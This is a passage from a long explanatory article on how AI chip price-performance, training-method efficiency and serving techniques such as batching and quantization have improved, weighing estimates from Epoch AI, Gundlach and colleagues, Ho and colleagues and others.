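Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on chips) at the cloud company Together AI, disputed the claim that hardware had hit a wall. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that existing hardware could deliver much more with better software, and with chips and models designed to suit each other. State-of-the-art training runs often reach only about 20% utilization, and inference is often in single digits. Fu also argued that current models lagged behind the hardware because developers had trained them on older chips. At the time, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to produce a model.

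The 20% utilization figure depends on which peak speed one divides by. DeepSeek-V3, one of Fu's examples, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of chip time, or 343 trillion FLOP a second for each chip. That is 17% of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, and 35% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. Adding a faster low-precision mode to a chip raises its peak speed immediately, so utilization falls until software can make good use of the new mode.

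Low utilization also fits Dettmers's account. If a chip generates text at 5% of its peak because it is waiting for data from memory, the other 95% is mostly arithmetic capacity that the memory is too slow to supply, which is his complaint about peak figures. Engineers can test how much of the idle capacity is usable by changing only the software and seeing how much faster the same chips run.

Companies that sell such software report large gains. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that its optimizer, Maxwell, tripled the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on Nvidia's B200 chips, beating every comparable published result for the newer GB300. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius raised output per GPU-hour 3.7× on the same chips by adding a shared store for KV caches, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable.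 Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Without the store, 60% of the work of reading prompts had gone into text that the system had already processed in the same session. All three companies have a commercial interest in these results, but the results are consistent with Fu's view that much of the idle capacity is usable.

The gains from higher utilization are limited too. Even 100% utilization, which no large training run achieves, would be a one-time gain of 5× over 20%, about as much as four years of price-performance growth at 49% a year. Fu's prediction about new clusters has held up better than Dettmers's dismissal of new hardware. GPT-6 Astra, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, came out nine months after their exchange and scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models.

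### What a dollar buys

Price data can test whether performance per cost peaked in 2018. In August 2026 Epoch AI published estimates covering purchases of 24 kinds of AI chip from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At the central rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

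The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the spending each quarter went to the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025, those two chips accounted for about $47.5 billion of the $60 billion in spending that Epoch AI tracked. The fastest growth in the series therefore came just after a period when chips could have seemed to have stopped improving.

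| Chip | Maker | First sold | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2025 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 2024 | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 2024 | 5.88 |

The Amazon and Google figures overstate those chips' price-performance relative to Nvidia's, because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. Price-performance could therefore rise without new technology if competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller margin.

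Measured this way, the GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. That is also about 49% a year, but the rate has not been steady. In the table, the GB300 offers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the A100, so the gain from the P100 to the A100, launched in 2020, was about tenfold. The yearly rate for Nvidia's top chips was around 75% up to 2020 and around 30% after it. Dettmers was right that progress had slowed, but it had not ended, since chips launched since 2020 have raised performance per dollar more than threefold.

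His one-off features could still account for the gain, if all that had changed was precision. Epoch AI's measure guards against this. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number:

performance = operations per second × bit width

The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second in both cases, so adding an 8-bit mode that is twice as fast as the 16-bit mode does not change this score.

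Multiplying speed by the number of bits corrects for lower precision only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. The GB300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 1.5 times higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI credits it with roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which matches its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gain per dollar would be about 25× since the P100 and about 2.4× since the A100. Part of the recent improvement therefore comes from 4-bit precision, the last item on Dettmers's list, but most of it remains at 8 bits.

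The series also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially depending on software, memory and links. It ends in December 2025, the month Dettmers published his essay, so it can be used to test his account of the past but not his forecast for 2026 and 2027.

### Inference gains that peak speed misses

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other software, widen the gap between a chip's peak speed and its useful speed. Their sessions build up very long contexts, so memory and the links between chips matter more than in a short chat. Epoch AI responded with its Inference Performance Index, a comparison that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

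Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates one GB300 at about 25 H100s on agent workloads, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The connections between GPUs account for some of the difference. The GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in a rack with a fast network, while the B300 HGX uses the same generation of silicon in groups of eight. Epoch AI estimates that each GPU in the B300 HGX provides only about half the capacity of one in the NVL72.

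*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses chip sales data to estimate that worldwide capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6× over the year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Most of the growth in both came from the industry making more and larger chips. The amount of agent work the world's chips can do per unit of 8-bit compute grew about 1.8× (4.6 ÷ 2.6). These figures depend on how well a model of chip performance on a typical workload represents real use.

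AgentX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures running systems directly (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed the identifying content. The benchmark replays these sessions on different chips with the original timing. In runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier steps, so a server with room for a large KV cache, which stores the results of earlier processing, can avoid processing most of it again.

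On another open model, Qwen3.5, Nvidia's B300 running at 4 bits delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar, counting the full cost of owning and running the system. In Epoch AI's series, the closely related GB300 delivers only 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. Comparing two Blackwell chips shows how much memory can contribute. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but in a DeepSeek test its KV cache held almost twice as many tokens, about 43 million compared with 22 million, because the model's parameters take up the same amount of space on both chips. The cache supplied 91% of the text needed on the B300 and 73% on the B200, which was running about half as many sessions.

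AgentX also gives reasons to distrust any single ratio. The H200, an H100 with more memory, was competitive with the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek when few sessions ran at once, and fell behind only when it ran short of memory. On the model MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-GPU servers beat the more expensive racks, partly because the software that directs requests around a rack became a bottleneck. Programmers had also done little to optimize the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 for the H100's generation, so some of the apparent improvement in hardware is due to the older chips' less optimized software.

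Nvidia's own comparisons have the same problem. Nvidia says the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. The chips are the same in both comparisons, but Kimi K3 is so large that the older system can barely serve it, which makes the ratio much larger. Gains like these come largely from fitting the hardware to a new kind of work, and they should shrink once chips have enough memory and fast enough links for it.

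Chip improvements that help inference can also help with training. Developers teach models to reason by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing what worked, and generating those attempts is inference. Pre-training benefits much less from a bigger KV cache.

### New chips in 2026

Dettmers expected rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027, and several new chips have arrived since he wrote. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026) that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in a test of short, single-turn requests at 8 bits. Amazon's Trainium3 did better still on the AgentX benchmark, where Chen and colleagues found that it delivered more performance per dollar than every chip except Nvidia's new Rubin, at every speed they tested. They attribute this partly to Amazon's low costs and partly to a design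 that can use its full memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Trainium3's lead over the GB300 at between 4% and 2.28×, but reports that the GB300 still produced the first token of an answer sooner.

The largest claims are Nvidia's for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on the AgentX sessions and cut the cost per token by a factor of up to 35. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. In November, Nvidia submitted Rubin to MLPerf, a set of industry-standard tests. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports gains in throughput per watt of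 more than 10× for agent work and up to 2× for training.

The 30× applies at one speed, 160 tokens a second for each user. This matters because every system gives each user slower output as it serves more users at once. In the MLPerf results that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Rubin system running five requests produced 804 tokens a second in total, or about 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests it produced 48,929 in total, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

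Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old rack can serve 2,000 users at 40 tokens a second each, but only 10 users at 160, which is close to its maximum speed. A new rack can serve 4,000 users at 40 and 300 at 160. The new rack can serve twice as many users of ordinary chat, and 30 times as many users who need very fast answers. Nvidia's 30× is a real gain for some customers, if the measurements hold up, but a poor estimate of how much more work a typical data center could do.

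Even so, Trainium3's results and a tenfold MLPerf gain make it hard to argue that rack-level improvement had run out by late 2026. Dettmers's forecast also allows for it to run out in 2027. The twofold gain in training speed is the relevant figure for effective compute in pre-training, but it is the manufacturer's upper bound and doesn't account for price. If a Rubin GPU cost 50% more than its predecessor, doubling training speed would raise performance per dollar by a third.

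## How much do better training methods contribute, and do they work at every scale?

Better training methods reduce the number of FLOP a developer needs, while cheaper chips lower the price of each FLOP. Published estimates of the reduction from better methods range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates cover different things. Some of the most important methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so no single yearly rate describes them all.

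### Where the savings come from

The largest savings have come from changes in architecture, the arrangement of a model's calculations. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, so it tends to lose earlier details. A transformer can access every earlier token directly. Optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters after each batch of text, have also improved. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every parameter, while the newer AdamW adapts the step size to each one.

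Better data saves compute because a model learns more from some text than from other text. A developer who removes duplicates and spam uses fewer FLOP training the model on text it learns little from. Reinforcement learning after pre-training rewards the model for correct answers, and can bring out abilities that would otherwise take a much larger pre-training run.

The balance between model size and data matters more as training runs grow. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, their formulas give about 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same compute.

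Gundlach and colleagues measured the smaller changes with ablation experiments. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | What it does | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range | 1.87× |
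| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the step size to each parameter | 1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size over the course of the run | under 1.05× |

These gains do not simply multiply. The separate results implied that reversing all of these changes except the optimizer would raise the compute needed by 3.43×, but it rose by only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an older part may work worse in a modern design than in the older design it came from, so reversing one change at a time can overstate its contribution. They also found that the papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later tests do. For both reasons, combining published improvements exaggerates the total.

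### The estimate from 231 models

The estimate that most later work starts from took the opposite approach. Ho and colleagues compared finished models instead of testing components. They collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on the same standard texts, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They then extended the Chinchilla formula so that a model's publication date changes how much its size and data count for:

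N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b measure how fast methods improve. If both are positive, a billion parameters in a 2022 model count for more than a billion in a 2015 model. Replacing N and D with N_eff and D_eff in the Chinchilla formula gives a predicted loss for each model. The estimates of a and b are the values that bring these predictions closest to the actual losses.

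Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so gains in the two multiply. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, effective compute doubles three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

The fit can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale because the data include models of similar size from different years and models of different sizes from the same year. In a made-up example, doubling compute lowers the loss by 0.10 among models from the same year, and the loss falls by 0.15 from one year to the next among models with equal compute. A year of better methods then lowers the loss as much as one and a half doublings of compute, or an increase of about 2.8×.

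In the real data, the central estimate was that required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The interval is wide mainly because the newest methods and the largest runs tended to appear at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Papers also tested their models in slightly different ways, and few usable models date from before 2017. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. When they fitted only the models that weren't transformers, they could not rule out that methods had become worse. According to Epoch AI, a later analysis with updated data put the efficiency gain at between 1.5× and 64× a year.

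The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who also works on these estimates, pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. He estimates that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Extending the trend over the nine years to 2023 gives the 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so most of the growth in effective compute came from bigger runs. Ho and colleagues warned that no models in their data showed a gain near 22,000×. They also suspected that some methods work better at larger scales, which their main formula didn't account for.

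### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues could trace only part of that total to particular inventions. The innovations they tested in ablation experiments explained a factor of less than 10. Others, which they estimated from published results, explained a further factor of less than 10. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained, so they tested whether the gains grow with the size of the training run.

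They trained a series of small transformers and LSTMs on the same web text, with the largest transformer at 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached for a given amount of compute C:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The exponents matter most here. The transformer's is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

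| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 220× |
| 10²¹ | 1,300× |
| 10²³ | 7,900× |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about six. The transformer would have looked like a useful but unremarkable improvement in a tiny experiment, but at the scale of a large 2025 training run it is equivalent to using thousands of times more compute. A 2017-style transformer, without the newer components in the ablation table, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so those components help by roughly the same factor at every scale.

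Moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also improves efficiency more at large scales. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of almost nothing around 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and almost 10× at 2 × 10²³. Kaplan's rule happened to be about right for the training runs of its time, and the error grew as developers applied it to larger ones. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 2× to 4× for the largest models.

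For a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for 846× (less than in the table above, because this transformer still follows Kaplan's rule), the Chinchilla correction for almost 10×, and everything else for about 2.5×. The first two make up 91% of the total when counted in orders of magnitude. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, which is about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations could explain the difference.

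The main weakness is how far they extrapolate. Their largest runs used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the figures for 2025 assume more than 100,000 times as much compute as anything they tested. In their sensitivity check, which starts from a lower central estimate of 3,360×, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. LSTMs have also had far less tuning than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The exact totals are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that two changes dominate held in every variant they tried.

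### The choice of reference method

If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs, its training efficiency would still have improved when measured against LSTMs. As its runs grew from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP, its advantage over an LSTM would have risen from 220× to 7,900×, a 36-fold improvement. Measured against its own 2018 method, it would have shown no improvement. The same effect produces the figures of 63% and 0% a year that Gundlach and colleagues get for one series of models.

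This matters for anyone who uses past rates to predict the gains from better methods at a fixed amount of compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that the 21,400× gain shrinks to 155× if training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining 155× comes from the switch to transformers. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues count contribute about 2.7× at that scale, which over eight years amounts to a halving every five or six years.

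Small developers have therefore gained much less than large ones from better training methods. A university group with 10¹⁸ FLOP gets a small fraction of the benefit that a leading company gets from the same published ideas.

A method can also lose its advantage at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers have to use compute on fairly large experiments to find out which ones still work at scale.

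### Mixture-of-experts

Most leading developers have adopted mixture-of-experts, a change to the transformer whose value at large scale is disputed. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces part of each layer with separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that a developer can then enlarge the model by adding experts while hardly changing the compute per token. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts, only about 3% of them process each token.

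Gundlach and colleagues took the gain from mixture-of-experts models to be about 2× at every scale, relying on published comparisons rather than their own tests. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a larger gain that grows with compute. Its fitted law predicts that at 10²² FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model with 3.1% of its experts active matches a dense model trained with more than seven times the compute. The researchers fitted the law to configurations with gains below 6×, and it correctly predicted the results of others with larger gains. Forethought cites a higher estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that gain also increases with scale.

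Other results suggest limits to the gains from mixture-of-experts models. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which routing brought diminishing returns as models grew, and another in which the benefit dropped sharply beyond 256 experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be roughly the same at every scale.

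If the gain does grow, even more of the historical progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated. Their 0% figure would also change, because mixture-of-experts models would become increasingly efficient relative to both dense transformers and LSTMs.

### How much comes from better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, was designed to isolate the effect of better data, which neither Ho and colleagues' fit nor Gundlach and colleagues' experiments could do. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on much more of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick out text likely to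 improve a model. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text cut the compute required by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 training recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give. Over the six years, that is an efficiency gain of 1.57× a year, which halves the required compute about every 18 months.

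Small experiments may understate the benefit of the recipes. Many changes to models keep very large runs stable or reduce the compute needed to process long documents, which brings no benefit in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Small experiments may also overstate the benefit of better data, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb it and still benefit from the extra volume. Forethought cites evidence that the advantage of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. Most of the collections in the experiment were also selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and the gain from choosing better pages from a fixed supply is limited. The experiment did not cover text that developers commission from experts or generate with other models.

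Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view of model recipes by a different route. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sorts progress into five kinds:

- improvements to the learning method itself, such as architectures and optimizers
- techniques that make long inputs practical
- engineering for a particular set of chips
- better data
- changes such as reasoning and image input, which add abilities and are hard to express as a saving

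He guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, the learning method has improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The engineering takes constant work because the chips keep changing, but its gains are limited because no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning method, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit, so they are not measurements. Still, 5× over seven years is about 1.26× a year, close to the 1.24× a year the 2026 experiment measured for model recipes.

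He is sceptical of Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years of work on transformers, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%, a 1.5× improvement. But the company's growth in compute already counts the new chips at 60% utilization, so attributing the repair to better methods would count it twice.

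### Estimates from benchmark scores

Estimates based on what models can do come out higher than estimates based on loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. Any two models can then be compared through the benchmarks that connect them, even if they never took the same test. To estimate the value of better methods, they assumed that

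capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×.

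The answer depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama families gave rates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20×, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their estimates range from 1× to 50×. The formula also uses one value of k for all methods, so it cannot represent gains that change with scale, such as the advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

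MIRI's catch-up estimate relies on fewer assumptions. Aaron Scher, who made it, chose 13 levels of capability, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each one, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was almost 60×.

One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, and when the first model to reach a level is inefficient, an ordinary successor looks like rapid progress. Scher removed both and got 16× and 44×, and the critic accepted that they were not the main cause. The critic also made a broader complaint that was harder to answer, which was that the method is unreliable because its rates for single levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. In a more extreme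 example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain each month compounds to 5¹², or more than 200 million×, a year.

The catch-up rate may also be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves part of the compute from training to inference. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

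| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Pre-training methods and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Forethought | Pre-training methods at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9× | none |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods in growing runs, 2012–2023 | 2.23× | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training methods and data, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
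| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark ability of leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

The rates are higher when the definition is broader. The lowest rates are for pre-training alone, with limits on the size of training runs. The highest rate includes post-training, learning from stronger models and tuning for benchmarks. A rate of 10× or more a year is hard to believe for architecture and optimizers alone. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would mean a million-fold difference in efficiency between two fairly similar designs.

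### The jump from reasoning training

Training models to reason looks like another large step. Epoch AI lists a roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems), about as large as the 7.2× that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer. The comparison overstates the gain from reasoning models, because they produce much longer answers and so cost more to run.

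SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate linear trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit progress since 2023 best on three of four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Part of this faster pace may come from a temporary surge in post-training compute.

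The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model learns from its successes, so it has to succeed sometimes. A few attempts are usually enough if it solves one problem in five, but if it solves one in a million, almost all the compute goes into failures. Forethought notes that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this kind of training. It also notes that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute in the way that Gundlach and colleagues did for transformers.

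### A steady stream or a few large steps

Architecture and training recipes seem to have improved in a few large steps, with small gains in between. The transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning training account for most of the measured progress, and the many smaller changes add up to much less than their separate results suggest. Data seems to have improved more gradually, although the public evidence comes from a handful of text collections. Ho and colleagues tested for a change in the rate of progress at several dates and found no clear slowdown after the transformer. But they had too little data to detect a modest change, and the growth in training runs would have kept the measured rate up even if new ideas had become rarer.

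If progress came steadily from many small, independent gains, saturation would appear as a gradual decline in what each new idea adds, and recent rates would be a fair guide to the next few years. If it comes in large steps, as it did for the textbook algorithms that Sherry and Thompson surveyed, a lull would not mean saturation, and past rates would be little help in predicting when the next step will come or how big it will be.

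When a method's advantage depends on scale, growth in compute can hide saturation, and a slowdown in that growth can look like saturation. With training compute growing 5× a year, the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM rises by about 87% a year without any new ideas. If compute grew only 1.5× a year, the advantage would rise by 17% a year. Anyone measuring against the LSTM would then conclude that methods had nearly stopped improving, even though only the growth in compute had changed. Forethought also raises the possibility that some methods may only become worthwhile at scales nobody has reached yet. If so, larger runs could produce gains that today's experiments cannot reveal.

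In the earlier example of a developer with a fixed budget, effective compute grew 89-fold in three years, assuming better methods contributed 3× a year. With the same improvement in chips, it would grow about 13-fold if methods contributed 1.57× a year, the rate measured in small runs, and about 3,300-fold if they contributed 10×, Epoch AI's guess. The 1.57× estimate is safer for pre-training on a fixed budget, because most of the higher estimates include gains from larger runs, post-training or copying stronger models.

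## What makes a trained model cheaper to run, and what do falling prices show?

After training, the price a customer pays for a task is the product of three numbers:

price of a task = tokens used × cost per token × markup

Serving methods lower the cost per token, and so does distillation, which produces a smaller model that needs less computation. A model that reasons more briefly uses fewer tokens. Competition reduces the markup, which is the ratio of price to cost. Studies of AI prices cover different combinations of cost per token, number of tokens and markup, and their estimates range from a fall of 7% a year to a 13-fold fall.

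### Batching and separate prompt processing

In the earlier H100 example, batching let a server with enough memory give 295 users the same speed as one. But answers differ in length, and with simple batching, slots that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done. If four requests need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the server runs for 1,000 steps and produces 1,600 tokens, when its four slots could have produced 4,000. Continuous batching gives each slot to a new request as soon as the old one finishes, which could multiply output by up to 2.5 in this case.

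Batching doesn't change the quality of the answers, but very large batches slow every answer down. Larger batches stop improving efficiency once the arithmetic units are always busy or the memory is full.

A model must process the prompt before it generates its first token. *KVServe* (2026) explains that this stage, called prefill, handles the prompt's tokens in parallel and mostly needs arithmetic. Decode, the stage that generates the answer, produces one token at a time and mostly needs memory bandwidth. If both stages run on the same chips, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress. Operators can avoid this by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, with hardware and batch sizes that suit each.

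The drawback is that the prefill chips have to send every conversation's KV cache to the decode chips. The 10 GB cache in the earlier example would take 0.2 seconds to cross a link that carries 50 GB a second. *KVServe* cites a cluster of 64 prefill servers that would have to send out about 260 GB a second to handle 32,000-token requests for the open model Qwen3-235B. Separating prefill from decode reduces idle time but not the amount of work, so it offers no further gains once both groups of chips are fully used.

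### Quantization from 16 bits to 4

Quantization stores a model's parameters, or weights, with fewer bits. The software takes a small group of weights, perhaps 64, and finds the range they cover. For 4-bit storage, it divides that range into 16 evenly spaced values and replaces each weight with the nearest one. If the group runs from −0.08 to 0.08, the values are about 0.011 apart, and a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.027. The software also has to store each group's range, so going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the stored weights by slightly less than a factor of four.

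The table applies this to the earlier example of a model with 30 billion parameters on one 80 GB H100, where each conversation needs a 10 GB cache. To produce the next token for every conversation, the chip has to read all the weights and caches.

| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second in total | Largest rounding error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
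| 16 | 60 GB | 2 | 84 | under 0.001% |
| 8 | 30 GB | 5 | 209 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 15 GB | 6 | 268 | 3% |
| 2 | 7.5 GB | 7 | 303 | 17% |
| 1 | 3.75 GB | 7 | 318 | 50% |

Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 more than triples the output, but going from 4 bits to 1 would add less than 20%, because at 4 bits the caches already fill most of the memory and account for most of the reading. Each bit removed also roughly doubles the rounding error. The errors partly cancel out because thousands of weights contribute to each result, and models usually lose little quality at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4. Unusually large weights make the loss worse because they stretch the range their group has to cover, which leaves coarser steps for the other weights.

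Quantization doesn't always increase speed either. A chip without 4-bit arithmetic has to convert 4-bit weights back to a longer format before multiplying them. Quantization then saves memory and reading time but no arithmetic, so it adds little speed when large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy.

### Storing and compressing the KV cache

The KV cache lets a model write 1,000 tokens after a 10,000-token prompt by processing about 11,000 tokens instead of about 10.5 million. Serving programs already use KV caches, so newer methods focus on fitting more of them into the available memory. Paged attention, for example, stores each cache in small blocks and adds blocks as a conversation grows. If a server instead reserved room for 32,000 tokens per conversation and the average conversation used 8,000, it would waste three quarters of the space.

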